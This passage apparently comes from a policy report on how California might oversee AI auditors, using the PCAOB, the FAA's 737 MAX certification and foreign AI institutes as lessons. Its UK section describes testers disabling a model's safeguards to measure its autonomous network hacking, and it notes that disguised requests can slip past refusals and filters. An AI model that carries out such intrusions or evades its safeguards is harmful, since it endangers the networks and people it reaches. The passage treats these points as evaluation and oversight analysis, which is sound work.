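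Reviewers also had little reason to be harsh, since the firm they criticized might review them or their friends next. GovOps could run into the same problem if it asked one IVO to repeat another's tests, so it would need to choose the pairs itself and pay for the work.

### What Congress built

In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* became law a month later and ended self-regulation for auditors of public companies. The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, and its employees do not work for the federal government. It can therefore pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector, which helps it recruit experienced auditors.

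A firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. Its application lists its clients and what each pays for auditing and other services. The firm also consents in advance to hand over any documents and testimony the board requests, and it can lose its registration if it later refuses. California's AI auditor registry does not require such blanket consent.

The board writes the standards that auditors must follow, inspects audit firms on a regular schedule and punishes violations. The biggest difference is that California's laws don't set a schedule for inspecting AI auditors. Registered AI auditors don't have to send GovOps their reports, so the agency could not pick a sample of audits to check even if it had the staff.

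For serious misconduct, the 2002 act let the board fine a firm up to $15 million or revoke its registration. But the board's disciplinary hearings are normally closed, and an appeal to the SEC suspends the penalty. The public doesn't learn of the penalty until the suspension ends, so a firm can keep signing audits for clients who don't know about the case.

Public companies pay most of the board's costs in proportion to their market value, regardless of which auditor they use or how the inspections turn out. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the board doesn't gain financially by punishing more firms. Legislators who want developers to pay for AI oversight could copy both ideas. But because there are only a few developers, each would pay a noticeable share and might expect some influence in return.

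Five full-time members run the board, and exactly two of them must be or have been certified public accountants. Congress was evidently more worried that the accounting profession would capture the board than that its members would lack expertise. That was reasonable, because the board could hire as many accountants as it needed. If a California board had a similar limit on former employees of AI developers, it might have almost nobody else, among its members or staff, who understood the models.

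The SEC appoints the members and must approve the board's budget and every rule it writes.

### Borrowed standards

Congress gave the new board 270 days to show the SEC that it was ready to work, which was far too little time to write a complete set of auditing standards. So on April 16, 2003, the board adopted the existing standards of the AICPA, the profession's own association, as interim rules, and the SEC approved them nine days later, according to the Federal Register (2004). They covered auditing, quality control, ethics and independence, among other subjects.

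The PCAOB adopted interim auditing standards so that auditors and companies would know which rules applied while it reviewed them one by one. Each rule number ended in a "T" for temporary, and in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of Interim Auditing Standards*, a board member called the standards "in a sense, written in disappearing ink". The board also took control of future changes. In March, the SEC (2003) warned the AICPA's standard-setters that any draft they had not finished by the deadline would need formal approval from both the board and the SEC.

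As of August 2026, the board's own standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work was due to take effect on December 15, more than 23 years after the board adopted the temporary version. *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) describes the preparations. An agency that adopts an industry's standards as a stopgap should expect to keep some of them for decades.

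### One standard, from 2004 to 2007

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors to report on a company's internal controls over its accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. In March 2004 the board adopted Auditing Standard No. 2, which set out how auditors had to do this. They had to give one opinion on whether the controls worked and another on management's own assessment of them. They also had to trace at least one transaction of every major type from start to finish each year, and could make only limited use of tests by the company's own staff.

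These requirements were all reasonable, but together they were very expensive. The SEC had estimated that the law's internal control section would cost a company an average of $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. In early 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including $1.3 million for the auditor. The surveyed companies were unusually large and had an incentive to overstate their costs, but exaggeration alone can't explain a gap that wide.

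The auditors' incentives raised the cost further. They were about to face the board's inspectors for the first time, and clients paid for any extra work. If the standard left it unclear whether they had to test a minor control, testing it was both safer and more profitable. The standard also treated a flaw as serious if there was a "more than remote" chance that it would lead to a material error, a threshold so low that a nervous auditor could apply it to almost any flaw.

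In May 2005 the board issued guidance urging auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. This did not solve the problem, so in May 2007 the board replaced the standard with a shorter one, Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors no longer had to give an opinion on management's assessment and could rely more on other people's work. The new standard also changed the threshold for the likelihood of an error from "more than remote" to "a reasonable possibility". A 2009 SEC study found that companies' average yearly cost fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after the changes, though part of the fall probably came from experience.

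Some auditors then did too little work. In 2010 the board's inspectors examined 309 audits of internal controls at the largest firms and found that in 46 (15 percent) the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still lists internal controls among the recurring problems.

The board had full-time experts, a profession to consult and a widely used 1992 framework for internal controls, and it still misjudged how auditors would read its first major rule. AI auditors could overreact in the same way, for example by running thousands of trivial tests because a rule says "comprehensive". GovOps should assume that its first technical rule will need a second version within a few years.

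GovOps would also find it harder to fix problems in its rules. The board could issue guidance to auditors while it worked on a new standard. If GovOps published guidance that changed what auditors had to do, California's ban on underground regulations could make that guidance unenforceable. It would be better to put a review date in the rule and require auditors to report their hours and costs, so that the agency has evidence for revising the rule by then.

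### What inspectors find

The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Inspectors choose some audits for particular risks, such as a bank's hard-to-value assets, and others at random. Firms have no say in the selection. Inspectors read the auditor's records and interview the audit team, and if they still have doubts, they send written comments for the firm to answer.

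The figure that gets the most attention is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Suppose a software company reports $80 million in revenue from long contracts, and its auditor accepts management's spreadsheet without reading any of the contracts. The inspectors would probably report a deficiency, even if the $80 million turned out to be correct.

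| Inspection year | All firms | Four largest U.S. firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The figures for 2020 to 2023 come from Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Inspectors Are Seeing Significant Improvements in Audits by Largest Firms*, and the later ones come from Jha. They don't show how common bad audits are overall, because inspectors pick audits where they expect to find problems. The mix of firms and risks also changes each year.

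The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that deficiencies rarely lead a company to correct its accounts, and counts one such correction among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. The center represents audit firms, but its count is still a good reason not to read a 23 percent deficiency rate as meaning that 23 percent of accounts were wrong. The count is weaker evidence that the audits were good, because an honest company's accounts can be right even if the audit was poor, and investors pay for an audit so that they don't have to rely on the company's honesty.

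This way of judging audits would suit GovOps, because an inspector can say that an auditor lacked evidence without proving that its conclusion was false. For example, GovOps could criticize an IVO for declaring a model safe after 40 hours of superficial testing without having to show that the model was dangerous. But the PCAOB's inspectors have a detailed standard for what counts as enough evidence, and GovOps would first have to write one.

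### Did the inspections improve audits?

Falling deficiency rates could mean that auditors are doing better work, or that they have learned what inspectors look for. In a 2016 study, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux measured the effect of inspections another way. He compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom were not open to inspection because foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The comparison is persuasive because both groups audited companies subject to American securities law, though countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways.

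Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor was subject to inspection, apparently because investors trusted the reported earnings more.

The published reports have been less useful for choosing an auditor. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies did not seem to treat them as a signal of quality, although they had paid attention to the old peer reviews. One likely reason is that the law keeps the board's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. That gives firms a strong incentive to fix the problems, but it hides the information that clients most want. If GovOps wants careful developers to seek out strict IVOs, it will have to publish more than the board does.

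The sudden improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the earlier trend would have brought the four largest firms' deficiency rate to between 14 and 17 percent, about twice the actual figure. He suspects that the board's new leadership or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. As evidence, he notes that the four firms' reports were dated across nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date.

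Kramer admits his explanation is speculative, and the timing alone proves little. Some of the improvement may well be real. The board's staff had credited the 2024 gains to more work in person, better training and closer supervision, and those changes could have kept improving audits. But audit regulators around the world reported slightly more findings in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The board's chairman says his staff are studying the causes.

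Outsiders can't settle the question because the law makes draft reports and firms' objections confidential. California could avoid this by having its regulator publish how many draft findings it dropped each year, without naming the clients. The regulator could also examine a purely random sample of audits every year, which would make the results easier to compare.

### The leaked inspection lists

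In January 2018, federal prosecutors charged six people over a scheme to tell KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, which of its audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had done poorly in inspections and had hired former board staff. According to the prosecutors, one of them brought confidential material with him, and a board employee who hoped to work at KPMG later passed on more. KPMG staff used the leaked information to review some of the chosen audits and improve the records before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle an SEC case over the leaks and over cheating on internal training exams.

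The lists were valuable because inspectors see only a small part of a firm's work. A firm that knows which part will be inspected can improve only that part, so its deficiency rate falls much more than its audits improve. If GovOps retested a sample of IVOs' assessments, it would also need to keep the selection secret. It would need to keep the tests secret too, since a developer that had seen them could train its model to pass.

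The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the board bar former staff from practicing before it for up to a year. That rule would not have stopped the employee who was still working at the board while looking for a job. A regulator of AI auditors could require its staff to report any talks with a possible employer, and could take them off that company's cases at once. It should probably also let only a handful of people see the inspection list.

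### The client still pays

Congress let companies keep paying the firms that audit them, but the 2002 law tried to limit the harm. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, rather than the executives who prepare the accounts. Auditors may not sell most consulting services to companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives helped the firm audit it within the previous year.

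These rules make it harder for one executive to buy a favorable opinion. They do less about the audit firm's general wish to keep a client that may pay it tens of millions of dollars a year. In 2011 the board asked for comments on requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. Companies and auditors objected to the cost and the loss of experience. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 for a bill to forbid such a requirement, and the board dropped the idea.

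The best evidence on what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there on pollution audits, published in 2013. When factories hired their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and secretly rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

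The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from payment alone. Auditing under Gujarat's old system was also far more dishonest than American accounting. Still, an effect this large should worry anyone designing a market for AI audits in which developers choose and pay the testers, as under SB 813. GovOps has no power to assign IVOs or collect money for a common fund, though the state would assign the embedded evaluators under AB 1.

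### A board that the SEC can replace

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave board members five-year terms and let the SEC remove them only for good reason. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that this limit on removal was unconstitutional. The justices assumed that presidents could not dismiss SEC commissioners at will either, so a president who thought the board was failing could remove neither its members nor the commissioners who oversaw them. The Court left the board in place, but the SEC can now dismiss its members at will.

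The SEC has used that power. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and in January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, to replace her (Ho 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Only one member of the previous board remained. In 2025 the House also passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision.

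The board's budget fell 9.4 percent to $362.1 million for 2026, and it planned for fewer staff, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). The chair's pay fell by 52 percent and other members' by 42 percent. The board completed 37 enforcement cases in 2025, 27 percent fewer than the year before, as Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports. In August 2026 it planned to close its office for investors' concerns, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

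Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The firms know their clients best, and the change could let the board inspect more audits. But a firm that helps identify the risky audits will have a fair idea of which ones will be inspected, and could tidy up those files beforehand.

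The board is still pursuing enforcement. In November it created five specialized enforcement units and warned 97 delinquent firms that they would lose their registration, according to PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). But its changes of direction show how much a technical regulator depends on whoever appoints its leaders, even when Congress has given it its own income. California has more freedom to protect a regulator's leaders. The 2010 ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't prevent the Legislature from giving members of a state AI board fixed terms and protecting them from dismissal.

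### What accounting had that AI lacks

New York began licensing certified public accountants in 1896, and by the time Congress created the PCAOB, American accountants had been writing formal auditing standards for more than 60 years. The board could therefore adopt the profession's rules quickly and hire inspectors who already knew them. The country now has more than 600,000 licensed accountants.

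GovOps has no comparable standards to adopt for frontier models. It could use existing standards on record-keeping and risk management as interim rules, but those would support only a narrow audit.

Timing is another difference. The board inspects an audit after the firm has signed it, often months later, and a company can correct its accounts if they turn out to be wrong. But a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded copies of it. Checking IVOs' work afterward would still help them improve, but for the most dangerous models someone would need to review the testing before release.

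With so few developers, a regulator of AI auditors could inspect every audit instead of a sample. But a small market also makes auditors harder to punish. When Andersen collapsed, its clients could move to four other large firms, and many people thought that was too few. If California had only two IVOs able to test for biological risks, suspending one for poor work would leave every developer dependent on the other.

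## The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing: delegated safety checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, whereas the PCAOB inspects an audit after the firm has signed it. People who want frontier models checked before release therefore often cite aviation as an example to follow. But the FAA leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX exposed serious weaknesses in that arrangement.

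### Who wants an FAA for AI

The best-known advocate of regulating frontier AI like aviation is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he argued that frontier models, like airplanes, are useful but can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test the models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse an unsafe release. Amodei left open whether a public agency would do the testing or authorize and inspect private testers.

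Within weeks, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the FAA passage in its analysis of SB 813. The committee noted that in 2024 Anthropic had still wanted to develop testing gradually.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would require less than the FAA does. A developer could release a model without prior approval. An outside evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which might be due only every six months, so a new model could be in use for months before the review. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as an unqualified evaluator, too little access or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and might have to go to court first. Those limits would make it harder for officials to favor one company but would also make the agency slower than the FAA.

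One of the framework's proposals would improve on SB 813 by letting the agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's rival proposal, which gives much more detail on how federal law would displace state law than on how anyone would measure risk.

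David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Other critics expect the industry to capture an AI regulator. In August, Amodei called this view part of a false choice (Fortune, 2026), but Boeing's history is some of the critics' best evidence.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

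Certification starts with design standards in federal regulations. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which standards apply to a new plane, and the FAA can add conditions for new features that the standards don't cover. For each standard, they agree on a means of compliance, the test or analysis that will show the design meets it. To show that a wing is strong enough, for example, engineers may bend a full-size wing under 1.5 times the heaviest load expected in service.

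For a control system, the standard depends on how much harm a failure could do.

| Hazard class | Typical effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Noticeably more work for the crew; perhaps some injuries | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope; a few people may die | About once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About once in a billion flight hours |

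Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, two such sensors will both do so in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, as long as their failures are independent. A system that acts only when both sensors agree can therefore be extremely safe even with fairly ordinary sensors. The hazard class largely determines whether a manufacturer has to pay for the second sensor.

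When the manufacturer has met every standard, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. It separately approves the factory's production system, and each finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The FAA has delegated some certification work to industry for more than 50 years. Under the present program, created in 2005, a company appoints a unit of its own employees to decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether a design complies. The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Delegates used to deal regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the present program, Boeing appointed and managed its own delegates, who dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk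 items and keep new or critical ones for itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, so it put larger engines on the 737, a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. The engines' size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) considered this a breach of both an FAA requirement and long-standing engineering principles.

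According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That classification depended on pilots recognizing and correcting the problem quickly, and federal guidelines assume they will respond within four seconds. Yet in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". A sensor that wrongly triggered MCAS once in 100,000 hours would have been acceptable for a major hazard, but that rate is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

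In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabilizer further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request learned of the redesign only after the first crash. Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

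Meanwhile, the FAA was handing over more of the work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to the company. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself and later delegated those too. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. The same plane had the same fault a day earlier but landed safely because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed after six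 minutes, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Expertise, incentives or concealment?

Investigators have offered three kinds of explanation, and each would call for a different remedy.

The FAA may have had too few people who understood the plane. The international panel counted 45 staff in the office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office supervised about 1,500 delegates, or more than 60 for each engineer. The Department of Transportation's inspector general counted 42 staff in 2020. A year later there were 47, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft program, and some were new to the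 work. The inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA's inspectors often reported paperwork errors rather than safety problems. GovOps would likely do the same if it had to oversee IVOs without technical staff, because finding paperwork errors doesn't require technical knowledge.

The FAA had some capable specialists, but the House committee found that managers had overruled them in Boeing's favor on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. More engineers would not have helped in those cases unless they also had more authority.

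There is strong evidence that incentives mattered. Boeing paid the delegates and controlled their careers. In its own 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. World of Aviation reported that the inspector general found cases in which the same Boeing engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required it. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. A delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

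Boeing also kept important information from the regulator. It withheld the simulator result as well as the documents on the redesign, although no rule required it to share the simulator result. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

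Concealment was only part of the problem. Courthouse News reported that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had changed MCAS, but that the agency's certification engineers and training officials told the Department of Transportation's inspector general they did not. The inspector general's office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still misunderstood MCAS. In a statement published by AJOT, the committee's senior Republicans similarly said that the process had worked as designed but relied on assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

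Missing information probably best explains why the FAA didn't catch the danger in MCAS. The international panel thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would likely have seen that the software could overpower other flight controls. Incentives explain why the people who knew those details didn't pass them on. In 2015 one delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Both concerns stayed inside Boeing. The delegates had the right expertise and asked some of the right questions, so hiring better delegates would not have solved the problem.

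### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA had to approve the delegates large manufacturers appointed, and managers who pressured delegates could face fines. The agency also had to check a critical feature's underlying assumptions about pilots' behavior before delegating decisions on that feature.

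These are sensible responses to what went wrong with MCAS, but they left the delegates on Boeing's payroll. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even while the FAA was retesting the MAX after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A developer could interfere with an AI evaluation in the same way, for example by telling testers which prompts the model handles well.

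The act also set up an expert panel, which concluded in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against delegates, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoffs (FAA, *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*).

On January 5, 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused emergency exit blew out of another MAX, an Alaska Airlines plane flying at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and no one had recorded the removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers and criticized the FAA's inspections.

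This was a manufacturing failure, so we can learn little from it about delegating design approval. But the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency itself had certified this plane. Taking a task back from a company is not enough if the government's inspector sees the same incomplete records that the company's inspector would have seen.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a delegate to approve a MAX that the delegate believed did not comply. Later that month it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new planes, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years. So Boeing entered 2026 with more authority than in 2024, though the FAA had more say over who used it. The inspector general's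 office still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule under which new versions of old planes can avoid some modern standards.

### Why the FAA still delegates

The best argument for delegation is that the FAA may be unable to do all the checks itself. To replace 1,500 delegates, it would have to expand its Boeing office more than thirtyfold, mostly by recruiting from Boeing. A manufacturer's engineers also know a particular plane better than any outsider could, which is why other countries' regulators delegate too.

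Defenders of delegation also often cite the safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in an accident. In the 20 years before the Lion Air crash, their fatality rate fell by 95 percent. This run of few deaths ended in January 2025, when a collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington killed 67 people, but certification did not cause that accident.

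The safety record of U.S. airlines is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in planes that the FAA had certified. Much of the improvement also came from better training, maintenance and air traffic control. The record does show that flying can be very safe under heavy delegation, at least when there are many other protections, but frontier models have far fewer of these.

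In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers warned against moving staff from early review to audits after certification. They argued that many planes might already be carrying passengers by the time an audit found an unsafe design. The same objection applies to AI rules that rely on yearly audits.

### How far the comparison holds

AI regulators would find aviation's numerical standards the hardest part to copy. Engineers know how often sensors fail because airlines have used similar ones for decades and investigators have studied the accidents. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways a frontier model might go wrong. The calculation for two sensors also depends on the sensors failing independently. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter to catch those it misses, but one disguised request could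 get past both. Multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates would make the system look much safer than it was.

The FAA itself has done worse with new technology. It grounded the 787 in 2013 after lithium batteries caught fire on two planes. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. MCAS was also new. Frontier models routinely raise new questions, so a regulator that kept the new and critical questions for itself would keep most of the difficult ones. It would also have much less time than the FAA, which took about five years to certify the MAX, because developers release new models every few months.

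The rules about people and information transfer much better. A developer might tell an IVO that a model will have no internet access, then add it a week before release. The IVO's report would describe a safer system than the one the public got, much as the FAA's view of MCAS was out of date after the redesign. Legislators could require developers to report such changes and IVOs to reconsider their conclusions. Until they do, GovOps could at least require an IVO to say exactly which version it tested.

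The embedded evaluators in AB 1 would need to report directly to the state's engineers, not through the developer's managers. Boeing's delegates had good access to the plane but depended on the company, while IVOs are independent but may get much less access. Evaluators assigned and paid by the state could have both good access and independence, but only if someone in government can understand their technical warnings.

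California could also copy the separation between the FAA and the NTSB. The NTSB does not certify planes, so it could blame the FAA for the battery fires and the missing bolts without judging its own work. If Cal OES waited too long to use its emergency powers under AB 1, some other body should investigate why.

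## AI oversight bodies in Britain, the European Union and New York

An embedded evaluator's warning would help California only if someone in government could understand it. Britain has hired a large team that could understand such warnings but has given it no legal powers. The European Union's AI Office has strong powers and is still recruiting the staff to use them. New York put frontier AI under the department that regulates its banks and insurers. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors.

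| | Who writes the technical rules | Who tests models | Where the experts come from | What officials can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nobody; the institute designs tests | The institute's own staff | Direct hiring, including from AI developers | Nothing |
| European Union | Outside experts drafted a voluntary code, and developers fill in much of the detail | Developers and the outside testers they choose; the AI Office can also test | Contract staff, outside contractors and a panel of 60 scientists | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the market |
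| New York | The new office | Developers | The financial regulator and whoever it recruits | Compliance with the state's disclosure and reporting duties |
| Illinois | Mostly the Legislature, in the statute | Developers, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The audit firms | Compliance, through lawsuits by the Attorney General |

### Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and took its present name in 2025. Its budget has been about £66 million a year. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is about as close to the center of government as GovOps, but its staff work only on advanced AI. According to the department's 2025–26 annual report, the institute has more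 than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

Several leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute came from the AI industry. The institute lists a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency.

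The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* presents the text of the EU's code of practice on AI with a statement from the people who drafted its safety chapter. They described how Britain recruited this team because they wanted Brussels to do the same. The British institute has its own headhunters, who have traveled to California to meet candidates. It hires much faster than most of government and pays technical staff far more than usual, advertising senior jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. GovOps would therefore be competing with a foreign government, as well as with the developers, for experts in its own state.

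The institute can't compel developers to do anything and depends on voluntary agreements for access to their models. In 2024, Politico reported that several major developers had still not let it test models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued the same year that the testers needed legal powers. DSIT now reports access agreements with the major frontier developers, which the government can cite as evidence that the voluntary approach has worked. Companies may also be more open with testers who can't fine them. But a developer that expected an embarrassing result could end its agreement, and the testers would have no remedy.

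The institute also doesn't certify models. It has described its evaluations as partial from the start and has declined to call any system safe. That is honest, but a regulator sometimes has to reach a decision. If GovOps had to decide whether an IVO's testing was good enough, the IVO could challenge that decision in court.

### A network that held for no time at all

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that shows both what a team like this can do and how quickly its work becomes outdated. The testers had built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practicing attacks) that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges had weaknesses planted for an attacker to find. According to the evaluation, Zero Energy had no intentionally planted way in, and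 its design had gone through a security review. The testers asked each model to find and exploit a way in without human help, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting with cyberattacks.

Experts spent five months building a cyber range with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and expected it to last for some time. In *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

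The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns against overinterpreting this result. The simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, a setup error gave the model a head start, and members of the public can't switch off the safeguards. The result is still alarming, because someone may steal a model or find a way around its safeguards, and many real companies have weaker networks than the simulated one.

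If GovOps had written Zero Energy into an audit rule in the fall of 2026 as the standard test of a model's hacking ability, it would soon have needed a new rulemaking to replace it, because by December the test could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Even these testers made a setup error, which they found because they understood their own network. An official who received the same result from an IVO would probably have seen only the score of 12 out of 12 and missed the error.

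GovOps could apply another of the institute's findings without much technical knowledge. In July 2026 the institute warned that a cheap test can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails with $50 of computing might succeed with $5,000. GovOps could therefore require each IVO to state how much computing and staff time it spent on every result. An ordinary auditor could check those figures against invoices and timesheets, and developers' customers could see which IVOs were skimping on tests.

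The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. If GovOps asked IVOs to keep their test records in a common format, such as Inspect's, a second tester could review the records more easily.

### The AI Office and its helpers

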